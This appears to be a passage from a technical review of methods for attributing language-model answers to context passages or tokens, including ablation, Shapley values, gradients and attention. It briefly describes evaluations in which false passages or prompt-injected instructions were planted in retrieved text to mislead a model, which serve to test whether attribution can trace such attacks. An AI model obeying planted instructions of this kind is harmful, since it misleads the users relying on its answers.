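The linear datamodeling score uses random ablations instead. For each ablation, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources and uses the sum as a prediction. The result is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which compares their order and ignores their scale. It equals 1 if the scores put every ablation in the right order. For the three duplicates, equal scores reach only 0.61 over the eight subsets, because they predict a higher probability with two copies than with one.

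Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 3 8B and on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA and two other datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which had 166 sentences on average, and CNN DailyMail consists of news articles for the model to summarise. They scored each sentence of a response separately and removed the top one, three or five sources. ContextCite's competitors were:

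- leave-one-out
- attention, the weights that control how much information each layer takes from each earlier token, averaged over the whole model
- gradient norm, the size of the gradient at a source's tokens
- semantic similarity, which compares an embedding of the source with an embedding of the statement

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four, and more ablations could improve it. It also did best in a smaller comparison on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, though it was less accurate when the sources were single words. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model doesn't show that it will work on another. This weakness may come from averaging the attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trained a method to combine the weights from different parts of the model to predict the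 effects of ablations, and reports quality comparable to that of methods that need much more computation.

### Ten retrieved documents

With ten documents instead of a hundred sentences, researchers can compute exact Shapley values and compare the approximations with them. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for 100 questions from each of two sets, Natural Questions (NQ), made up of Google searches, and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. Each question came with five relevant documents, four that were on the same topic but didn't help answer it, and one irrelevant document. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and took the log-probability of the original response as $v$.

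With 100 sampled subsets instead of 1,024, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both correlated with the exact Shapley values at above 0.95. Nematov and colleagues then searched exhaustively for the $k$ documents whose joint removal lowered the log-probability most, and counted what share of them each method had ranked in its top $k$. These are the results for the most damaging pair with the model Mistral 7B, where guessing would give 0.20:

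| Method | NQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 samples | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ContextCite, 100 samples | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kernel SHAP, 32 samples | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ContextCite, 32 samples | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Leave-one-out needs only ten removals. It did slightly better than ContextCite with 32 samples on BioASQ, but much worse on Natural Questions. Even the exact Shapley value missed about a fifth of the documents. Some misses are expected, because the Shapley value averages a document's effect over subsets of all sizes, whereas the target concerns removing two documents from the full set.

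Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions about fictional places, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In one, two near-identical documents describe the traditional greeting in Blimpton, which involves touching elbows. Whichever document came first got the higher score, which they call a position bias. Their printed answers suggest a simpler explanation. The model copied its wording from the first document each time, writing "touching elbows while saying" with one order and "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase" with the other. Since forced scoring measures the probability of that exact wording, the document that supplied it should score higher.

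Another question is about the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and the other gives Vael's salary. Every method gave the salary document the higher score, whichever document came first, and the same was true on average across 20 such questions. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the linking document, which here is the one that identifies the actor. In this example, though, the salary document also names Vael and describes her as one of the highest earners, so a model might well guess the answer from that document alone. If it did, the linking document's lower score would be accurate.

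### Searching long contexts in groups

Sampling takes a lot of computation when the context has hundreds of passages. TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' method, narrows the search in stages. It divides the passages into more than $K$ groups, where $K$ is the number of passages wanted, and scores each group as if it were a single source. It then keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage.

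For 200 passages and $K = 5$, the search begins with eight groups of 25. Five more rounds, each with at most ten groups, narrow these to single passages, so the search needs at most 58 group scores instead of 200 passage scores. Any method can supply the scores. With Shapley values estimated from $e$ random orders, the number of model queries grows as $K e \log n$ instead of $e n$. TracLLM also averages only the largest changes each group makes, and it can combine several scoring methods by taking the highest score.

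Wang and colleagues proved that, with exact Shapley values and a large enough $K$, the search finds every responsible passage when each of them is enough on its own for the answer, or when the answer needs all of them. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases, which can occur in real contexts, for example when an answer needs two facts and several passages state each one.

In their tests, they planted text that made a model give a wrong answer and checked whether each method could find it. One attack added five false passages to the database for every question, and the model received 50 retrieved passages. On Natural Questions with the model Llama 3.1 8B, the precision and running time per question were:

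| Method | Precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Shapley value, 10 random orders | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 32.5 |

Leave-one-out did badly because each false passage could usually produce the wrong answer by itself, as with the three duplicates. This helps the method that tries each passage alone, which came within two points of TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time. In tests with five copies of a planted instruction, the single-passage method matched TracLLM's precision on two datasets and came within a point on the third. TracLLM's advantage should be larger when an answer needs several passages together, but these attacks rarely required that.

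### Replacing the model with its nearest neighbours

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids ablations. It stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it in its sentence. To attribute a response token, it embeds the question and the response up to that point and finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings. These entries vote on what the next token should be. A set of context tokens has the value 1 if this vote predicts the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

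Computing exact Shapley values for this voting system takes time proportional to the square of the context's length, or to the length itself if only one neighbour votes, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. In the bridge example, the "2019" in passage A would score highly because similar words precede it. Only a context token identical to the response token can get a positive score, so the age "34", which the model calculated from a birth year, would have no source unless that number also appeared in the context.

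On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage that each short answer comes from, TokenShapley identified the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 examples with Llama 3. A method that directly compares the model's internal representations reached 83.9%. On news summaries, removing TokenShapley's top sentences lowered the log-probability by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 ablations. These Shapley values describe the voting system, and the language model may not depend on the same tokens. TokenShapley is probably better at finding where a phrase appears in the context than at finding what caused the model to write it.

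### Tests that resemble the methods

Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, TokenShapley, TracLLM and AttriBoT, the fast approximation of leave-one-out, on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They point out that the usual tests favour methods built on the same operation. One test removes the top source and measures the drop, as leave-one-out does. Another checks how well a method predicts the effects of random ablations, which ContextCite learns to do. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score, between 0.77 and 0.97, in all nine combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison. TokenShapley, which removes nothing, scored between 0.11 and 0.56.

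AttriBoT caused the largest drop at $k = 1$ in six of the nine combinations. ContextCite caused the largest drop in the other three, all on Llama 3 8B. On TyDi QA, its drop was 64.2, compared with 38.9 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out would have caused at least as large a drop as ContextCite there, so AttriBoT's approximations must often have missed the most influential source, unless the two methods ran under different conditions.

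Trinh and colleagues propose testing whether the model answers correctly. They measure how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only the top $k$ sources, and how much of that gain is lost when those sources are removed. With the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 and $k = 3$, TracLLM's top sources preserved the entire gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it, so the other sources must have held much of the same information. The test is useful for finding helpful passages but less suitable for contributive attribution, because a passage that caused a wrong answer gets no credit and half of the test still depends on removing text.

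If a source's contribution means the effect of removing it, a removal test is the right one, and TokenShapley's low scores are evidence against the method. But the test measures only how accurately a method predicts the effects of removing sources, so a high score for ContextCite is no evidence that those effects are a good measure of how the model used its sources.

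## Gradients as a measure of which tokens matter

Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the answer's probability is to each token in the original context. A single calculation scores every token, however many there are, whereas ablation methods run the model again on altered contexts.

The calculation starts from the tokens' embeddings. Suppose someone added 0.001 to one of the numbers in an embedding, ran the model again and divided the change in the output by 0.001. For smaller and smaller changes, this ratio approaches the partial derivative of the output with respect to that number. A token whose embedding has 4,096 entries has 4,096 partial derivatives, which together form its gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation computes every derivative in a single backward pass through the model's layers, so there is no need to change the entries one at a time.

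### Turning a gradient into a score

Let $f$ be the output of interest. It could be the log-probability of the response, or the raw score that the model gives to one token before it converts such scores into probabilities. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of context token $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. The gradient norm measures the size of the gradient:

$$\text{GN}(i) = \lVert g_i \rVert_1 = \sum_d |g_{i,d}|$$

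where $d$ runs over the entries of the embedding. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use this version. Others take the square root of the sum of squares. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding:

$$\text{GI}(i) = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_d g_{i,d}\, x_{i,d}$$

An invented token with only two entries, 0.5 and −0.2, and derivatives of 2 and 1 has a gradient norm of 2 + 1 = 3. Its gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8, which is how much the output would fall if both entries shrank to zero and the output changed linearly. The gradient norm doesn't correspond to any particular change in the output. It is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a passage that favoured "2019" from one that favoured "2018".

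A passage's score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores. With gradient norms, this favours long passages because every extra token adds to the sum. With gradient times input, positive and negative scores can cancel. Scoring a single statement means taking $f$ to be the log-probability of that statement alone, and each further statement needs another backward pass.

### Where the slope misleads

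Yin and Neubig describe gradients as an approximation to the effect of erasing a token. But a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change in an embedding, and removal is a large one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how far apart the two can be with a function of one number:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

This function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Suppose the input is $x = 2$ and removing it means setting $x$ to 0. Removal changes the output by 1. But at $x = 2$ the output has saturated, meaning the function is flat there, so the gradient, the gradient norm and gradient times input are all 0.

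Gradient times input can also overstate the effect of removing an input. The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ is flat up to $x = 1$ and then rises. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 2, but removing the input changes the output by only 1.

A token's probability saturates when a language model is nearly certain of it. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the slope of one token's probability $p$ with respect to its raw score is $p(1 - p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.90 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Other things being equal, the more firmly passage A establishes "2019", the smaller the passage's gradient becomes. Differentiating the raw score instead avoids this flattening, although the layers inside the model can still saturate.

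Gradients don't solve the problem of duplicated facts either. Suppose that three passages state the year, each contributes 1 to $x$, and the output is Sundararajan and colleagues' function of $x$. With all three present, $x$ is 3, where the function is flat, so every passage gets a gradient of 0 and a leave-one-out score of 0.

### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

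$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives 1, which matches the effect of removal.

With a real context, all the embeddings move together, and a token's score is the sum over its embedding's entries. The scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the three duplicated passages, the gradient is 1 until the total reaches 1, a third of the way along the path, so each passage gets 1/3. This equals its Shapley value, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns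 the whole score to $x_1$ because it is smaller than $x_2$ along the whole path, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the scores add up as completeness requires and adding steps if they don't. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so integrated gradients with 100 steps takes more computation than leaving out each of the 41 sentences in an average HotpotQA context in turn, but much less than leaving out each token.

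The result also depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding made entirely of zeros. It corresponds to no actual token, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* tested four baselines on two retrievers. It measured faithfulness by altering document tokens in order of their scores, with higher values being better:

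| Baseline | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token for an unknown word | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Zeros | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Mask token | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Padding token | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The unknown-word token did best on both, but the choice remains open for the models that write answers. Many of them have no such token because they can represent any text in smaller pieces.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that integrated gradients can fail too, when the function is flat along the path. This happens with $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ if both inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero. The inputs are then equal all along the path, so both gradients are always 0 there. Yet removing either input alone changes the output from 0 to 1. HETA adds the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. The second derivatives detect the effect in this example, but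 they would be 0 in the saturation example, because that function is completely flat around $x = 2$.

### Why this token instead of another

A single predicted token reflects several decisions. Yin and Neubig's example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". In such cases, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

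Yin and Neubig therefore ask why the model produced a target token $t$ instead of a chosen alternative $u$, called the foil. With $q$ for a token's raw score, the contrastive gradient is

$$g^*_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big[q(t) - q(u)\big]$$

This replaces $g_i$ in the gradient norm or in gradient times input. The word "dog" raises the score of "barking" over the foil "crying", while "stop" raises it over the foil "walking".

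The subtraction cancels evidence that the two tokens share. Suppose the word "year" in the question about the bridge has a gradient of (3, 1) for both "2019" and "2018", because it indicates that the answer is a year but not which one. Its ordinary gradient norm is 4 and its contrastive norm is 0. Suppose the token "2019" in passage A has gradients of (2, −1) for the answer "2019" and (−1, 0) for "2018". Its ordinary norm for "2019" is 3, which ranks it below "year", but its contrastive gradient is (3, −1), and the norm of 4 ranks it above "year".

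Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the deciding word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" requires "themselves" instead of "herself". On GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), contrastive scores identified the deciding words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random scores. In most cases the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This is encouraging for retrieval, where a passage may be thousands of tokens before the answer. However, the test assumes that the model relies on the grammatically deciding word, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

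They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gains are small, and an explanation can help people predict a model's choices without correctly describing how the model works.

A contrastive score compares the model's token with only one alternative, the foil, which someone has to choose. In retrieval-augmented generation, a natural choice is the token the model would have written without the retrieved text.

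### Finding the tokens that depend on the context

Qi and colleagues use this foil in MIRAGE, a method for attributing answers to retrieved documents. It adapts an earlier framework for machine translation and has two steps.

The first step finds the tokens in the answer that depend on the context. It scores the original answer twice, with all the documents present and with none. At each position $i$ this gives two next-token distributions, $P_i$ with the context and $P'_i$ without it. MIRAGE measures the difference as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

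$$m_i = \text{KL}(P_i \,\Vert\, P'_i) = \sum_v P_i(v) \log \frac{P_i(v)}{P'_i(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it has no upper limit. Suppose that the model answers "It reopened in 2019", and that removing the context lowers the probability of "2019" from 0.90 to 0.05 and that of "in" from 0.99 to 0.98. Grouping all other tokens together, the divergence is about 2.4 for "2019" and 0.003 for "in".

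MIRAGE selects a token if its divergence is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the answer. Qi and colleagues call this version uncalibrated. A calibrated version uses a fixed threshold, chosen to match a set of human-labelled examples as closely as possible.

The second step attributes each selected token to tokens in the context. If $y_i$ is the selected token and $y'_i$ is the one the model would write at that point without the context, the score of context token $c_j$ is

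$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big[\,p(y_i) - p(y'_i)\,\big] \big\rVert_2$$

where the model computes both probabilities with the context present, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. In the bridge example, the score might show which context tokens influenced the choice of "2019" over "2018". MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring context tokens, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence gets all the citations that its selected tokens produce.

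If the model would write the same token without the context, only less confidently, then $y_i$ and $y'_i$ are identical, so the two probabilities cancel and every context token scores 0. The first step can therefore select a token that the second cannot attribute. The score also loses the sign, as any norm does.

MIRAGE takes two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each selected token. The compute it needs therefore depends more on the length of the answer than on the number of sources. Timings of Llama 3.1 8B in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* imply that one backward pass takes about as long as four forward passes. Attributing an answer with five selected tokens would then take the equivalent of about 22 forward passes, and one with 20 selected tokens would take about 82. Exact leave-one-out on 41 sentences takes 42 forward passes.

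### How well MIRAGE's citations hold up

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE in 2024 on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had judged whether each retrieved document supported the answer. A multilingual model had written the answers, but the dataset does not record the order of its documents. Qi and colleagues shuffled them up to 200 times per question until the model reproduced the original answer, and kept the 1,144 test examples where it did. For comparison, they used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. The MIRAGE figures below are for the top-5% filter:

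| Method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |
| Entailment model, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated on 142 examples | 86.7% |

MIRAGE did about as well as the entailment model without needing a translator or a second large model, but stronger entailment models do better. Qi and colleagues also tested MIRAGE on all 4,720 test examples, using forced scoring and only its first step. The calibrated version agreed with annotators 86.9% of the time, while a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on 250 labelled examples reached 94.1%. All these figures measure corroboration, because the annotators judged whether the text supported the answer.

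The other test used ELI5, a set of questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr β and LLaMA 2 Chat, wrote long answers from five documents and cited them. Qi and colleagues removed those citations and had MIRAGE supply its own. An entailment model then judged both sets. Recall rewards sentences whose citations support them, precision penalises unnecessary citations, and F1 combines the two:

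| Model | Citations by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE's higher recall barely offset its lower precision. Part of MIRAGE's lead came from citing more often. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences uncited and LLaMA 2 left 62.4%, and uncited sentences score zero. Neither model had been trained to cite, so the result is weak evidence about newer models that have been.

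One of MIRAGE's apparent errors shows why an entailment model is an imperfect test of which documents influenced an answer. An answer about overbooked flights began "According to a report from Science ABC". Two of the documents had that name in their titles, but only one contained the facts in the sentence. MIRAGE cited both, and the entailment model accepted only one. But both titles probably made the name more likely to appear. If so, MIRAGE was right that both documents influenced the name, although citing both misleadingly suggests that both support the claim.

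Newer work supports MIRAGE's first step. Abbas and colleagues tested ways to tell claims the model remembered from claims it took from the passages. Comparing the model's distributions with and without the context at the disputed token scored 0.79 on average, while similar comparisons over the whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70. They knew which token was in dispute because they had altered that fact themselves, whereas MIRAGE has to find it. The result also provides no evidence about the gradients in the second step.

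*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* reports that methods based on Shapley values were far more faithful than MIRAGE or ContextCite. It attributes the gap to these two methods not scoring each output token separately. That explanation is odd for MIRAGE, which does score output tokens separately and merges the scores only to produce citations for a sentence. The comparison may have used the merged scores.

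### Predicting ablations from attention

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* looks for a signal that takes less computation to obtain than a gradient. A model already computes attention weights as it generates text. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. Some heads are more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head concentrated on the distances of the three goals, and two others on seemingly unrelated text.

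The method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. The score of a source $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random ablations. ContextCite fits a new surrogate model for every response, but AT2 learns one set of coefficients per language model and reuses it.

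Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 responses. After training, AT2 scores a new response in less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. AT2 attributed the reasoning model's final answers partly to its written reasoning. On both the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 consistently beat the gradient norm and matched ContextCite when ContextCite used a substantial number of ablations. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Using AT2 to select which passages to keep also improved answers on HotpotQA, more than using ContextCite with 32 ablations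 did.

As with ContextCite, these tests resemble the method's own training. The gradient baseline was also the simplest kind, a sum of gradient norms, which had already performed worse than ContextCite in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. The comparison is good evidence against using gradient norms to predict the effects of ablations, but it doesn't show how well integrated or contrastive gradients would have done.

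### Gradient methods on newer models

Researchers have since tried the more refined gradient methods on newer open-weight models, with mixed results. *GrAInS* (2025) used gradients to find influential tokens, with the aim of steering a model's behaviour. It compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated gradients were the most reliable, both for language models and for models that also process images.

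Integrated gradients did less well against methods of other kinds. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses its own propagation rule to trace the correct answer token back through the layers to the input. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was more faithful than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on questions about facts, reading comprehension and film reviews. The people who designed the winning method also ran the comparison, as with AT2, and they had less reason to optimize the competing methods.

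Rankings of attribution methods also depend on the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that when a test keeps or removes tokens according to their scores, a method that gives many tokens high scores can keep more of the text than one that concentrates on a few. The paper corrects for this by equalising the amount of text kept, and finds that methods identify different kinds of evidence. Some find a small set of tokens that is enough for the answer, some find a broad set that covers most of the evidence, and some spread their scores over nearly everything. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient methods with ablation on six models but only seven prompts, too few to establish a general ranking.

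The most direct check is to compare each token's gradient score with the effect of ablating it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) did this for integrated gradients on a small Gemma 4 model and on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token in ten randomly chosen responses. The suggested reason is that most tokens have scores close to zero, where noise has more influence. If so, integrated gradients can still be useful for finding the few tokens that matter most, but small differences among the other scores mean little.

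## Scores on tokens that carry no information

A token map colours each token of the prompt by its score. For a long prompt, it usually shows a few bright tokens and many faint ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list the scores ContextCite gave to single words after Llama 3 8B counted the field goals of 20 to 30 yards in a report of an American football game. The word "26", from a sentence about a 26-yard field goal, scored 7.28. By the eighth word on the list, "second", the score had fallen to 0.77.

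The top word there makes sense to a reader. In many maps, some of the brightest tokens are commas, line breaks, words such as "the", or parts of the instructions. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, gave the name "token noise" to a model's sensitivity to such details, and in November 2026 rewrote the study with newer open-weight models. The prompt offers flight A, which costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes 2 hours. It ends by asking for a single letter, A or B. Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 words and line breaks and estimated a Shapley value for each, starting from a prompt with an underscore in place of every word. The table gives results for Meta's model Muse Glimmer in log-odds, where positive numbers favour flight A:

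| Word | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| "B." (end of the instruction) | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "B:" (label of the second flight) | −0.95 | −1.75 |
| "or" | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$200" | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | 1.50 |

Ignoring sign, the prices and travel times received only 11.2% of the total credit, compared with 8.2% if all 49 pieces had received equal credit. Yet the last column shows that the model's choice depended heavily on each of these facts. Shapley values average over prompts in which most words are missing, and "2 hours" means little when only underscores surround it.

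### Error, sensitivity and filler

A high score on a token that carries no information may be an error in the attribution method. Gradients extrapolate from a tiny change, and sampled estimates vary with the sample. In a long prompt, even small errors produce many falsely high scores. If 2,000 irrelevant tokens have scores that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 45 of them will exceed 0.2 by chance.

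The model may also be truly sensitive to the token. Mohammadi inserted four invisible zero-width spaces after the question about flights, and Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing flight A rose from 0.438 to 0.531. A fifth space brought it down to 0.500. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the same probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the models, so random variation between generated answers did not cause the changes.

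Such an effect can look large on one scale and small on another. The larger Gemma 4 31B never gave flight A a probability above 0.001 with any number of blank lines in the prompt, but the log-odds of that answer varied over a range of 5.19. ContextCite, which works with logits, could therefore score the blank lines as important. A leave-one-out score based on the log-probability of the answer "B" would stay below about 0.001, because the probability of "B" stays close to 1.

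The third cause is that some tokens in the answer don't depend on the retrieved passages. If the model writes "According to the passages, the bridge reopened in 2019," the token "to" follows "According" whatever the retriever found. Its gradient with respect to the context is still not exactly zero, because every token in the prompt slightly changes the model's activations. Attributing the whole sentence mixes these small scores with the scores for "2019". Rescaling the scores for each generated token to the same total makes this worse, because the map then shows the sources of "to" as brightly as the sources of the year.

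### Fifty tokens from a security prompt

Hannan (2026), in *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*, checked whether attribution points to the flawed code when a model detects a security flaw. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, answered yes or no after receiving labelled example programs that a retriever had picked for their similarity to the program under test. Hannan scored every prompt token using integrated gradients with a zero baseline, then examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Roughly 40% to 52% of them were in the examples. Fewer than 2% were in the flawed code, which for three of the four datasets meant the text that programmers later changed to fix the flaw.

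These percentages need comparing with how much of the prompt each part fills. In the table, the shares of the prompt come from average token counts for all the flawed programs, and the shares of the top 50 are averages for the flawed programs that the model correctly flagged:

| Dataset | Examples: share of prompt | Examples: share of top 50 | Flawed code: share of prompt | Flawed code: share of top 50 |
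|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul Python | 77% | 48% | 1.02% | 0.88% |
| SVEN Python | 75% | 48% | 1.04% | 0.46% |
| PyVul JavaScript | 82% | 53% | 1.42% | 0.55% |
| NodeMedic | 71% | 44% | 2.32% | 1.23% |

The 50 highest-scoring tokens included fewer from the examples than a random draw would have, so the examples' scores were not unusually high. The flawed code did no better than chance either, which is more worrying. The top-50 tokens outside the examples came from the program under test and from about 120 tokens of instructions, probably mostly from the instructions. When Hannan ranked only the program's tokens, flawed code made up 8% to 16% of the top 50, so it would have appeared more often in the overall top 50 if many of the program's tokens had been there.

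Hannan suggests that the examples may really have driven the answers, that integrated gradients may work poorly on long structured prompts, and that some flaws are missing safety checks, which leave nothing to highlight. The model's answers help distinguish these explanations. On PyVul Python, the model flagged 148 of 295 flawed programs, and its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 80 of the 295 repaired ones. If each repaired program is the counterpart of a flawed one and came with similar examples, the repair changed the answer in at least 68 pairs. The model therefore often responded to the code that the attribution ranked no better than chance. Repairs that only add code explain part of this mismatch, but error in the method probably explains some of it too.

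### From token scores to passage scores

Weak noise can put the wrong passage first once someone pools token scores into passage scores. Suppose a passage about trout has 200 tokens that score 0.01 each. Passage A has 20 tokens, of which "2019" scores 1.0 and the others 0.01 each. Different ways of pooling give:

| Passage score | Trout passage | Passage A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.06 |
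| Maximum | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the five highest | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Summing ranks the trout passage first because its 200 small noise scores add up to more than passage A's one strong score. This happens with gradient norms because they are never negative, so the noise adds up. Signed errors that scatter around zero mostly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 200 tokens would typically be about 0.14, too little to rank the trout passage above passage A.

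The mean corrects for length but dilutes strong evidence in a long passage. If "2019" were in a 200-token passage and the other 199 tokens still scored 0.01, the mean would be 0.015. A short passage of uniform noise at 0.02 would score higher.

The maximum avoids both problems, but a single false highlight, such as a comma with a score of 1.2, can distort it. Long passages also keep some advantage because they have more chances of an extreme error. With normally distributed errors, the largest of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 200 is 2.7. The maximum also undervalues a passage that contributes through many words, as in a summary. Averaging the few highest scores is a reasonable compromise, but it requires choosing how many to include.

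Wang and colleagues compared TracLLM with summed gradient norms. The gradient method had a precision of 0.05 to 0.08 in documents of more than 10,000 words with five planted copies of an instruction, and 0.11 on Natural Questions with 50 retrieved passages, up to five of them false. Guessing would have done about as well. They suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. Differences in passage length can't explain the results for the planted instructions, because every passage there had 100 words. Duplication might explain them, because each copy was enough to produce the wrong answer and gradients can miss duplicated evidence.

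*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dilution when looking for the training documents behind an answer. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. The evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text obscured it. In one test, the training set also contained misleading documents in the same format as the question. A basic gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised this to 30%, using a different loss function instead raised it to 35%, and both changes together raised it to 100%.

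The new loss replaced the log-probability $\log p$ of each token with its log-odds, whose gradient is larger:

$$\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

During training, the model assigns each token in a document its own probability $p$. When $p$ is close to 1, the token contributes almost no gradient under the ordinary loss, even if it contains the fact in question. Dividing the token's gradient by $1-p$ restores its weight.

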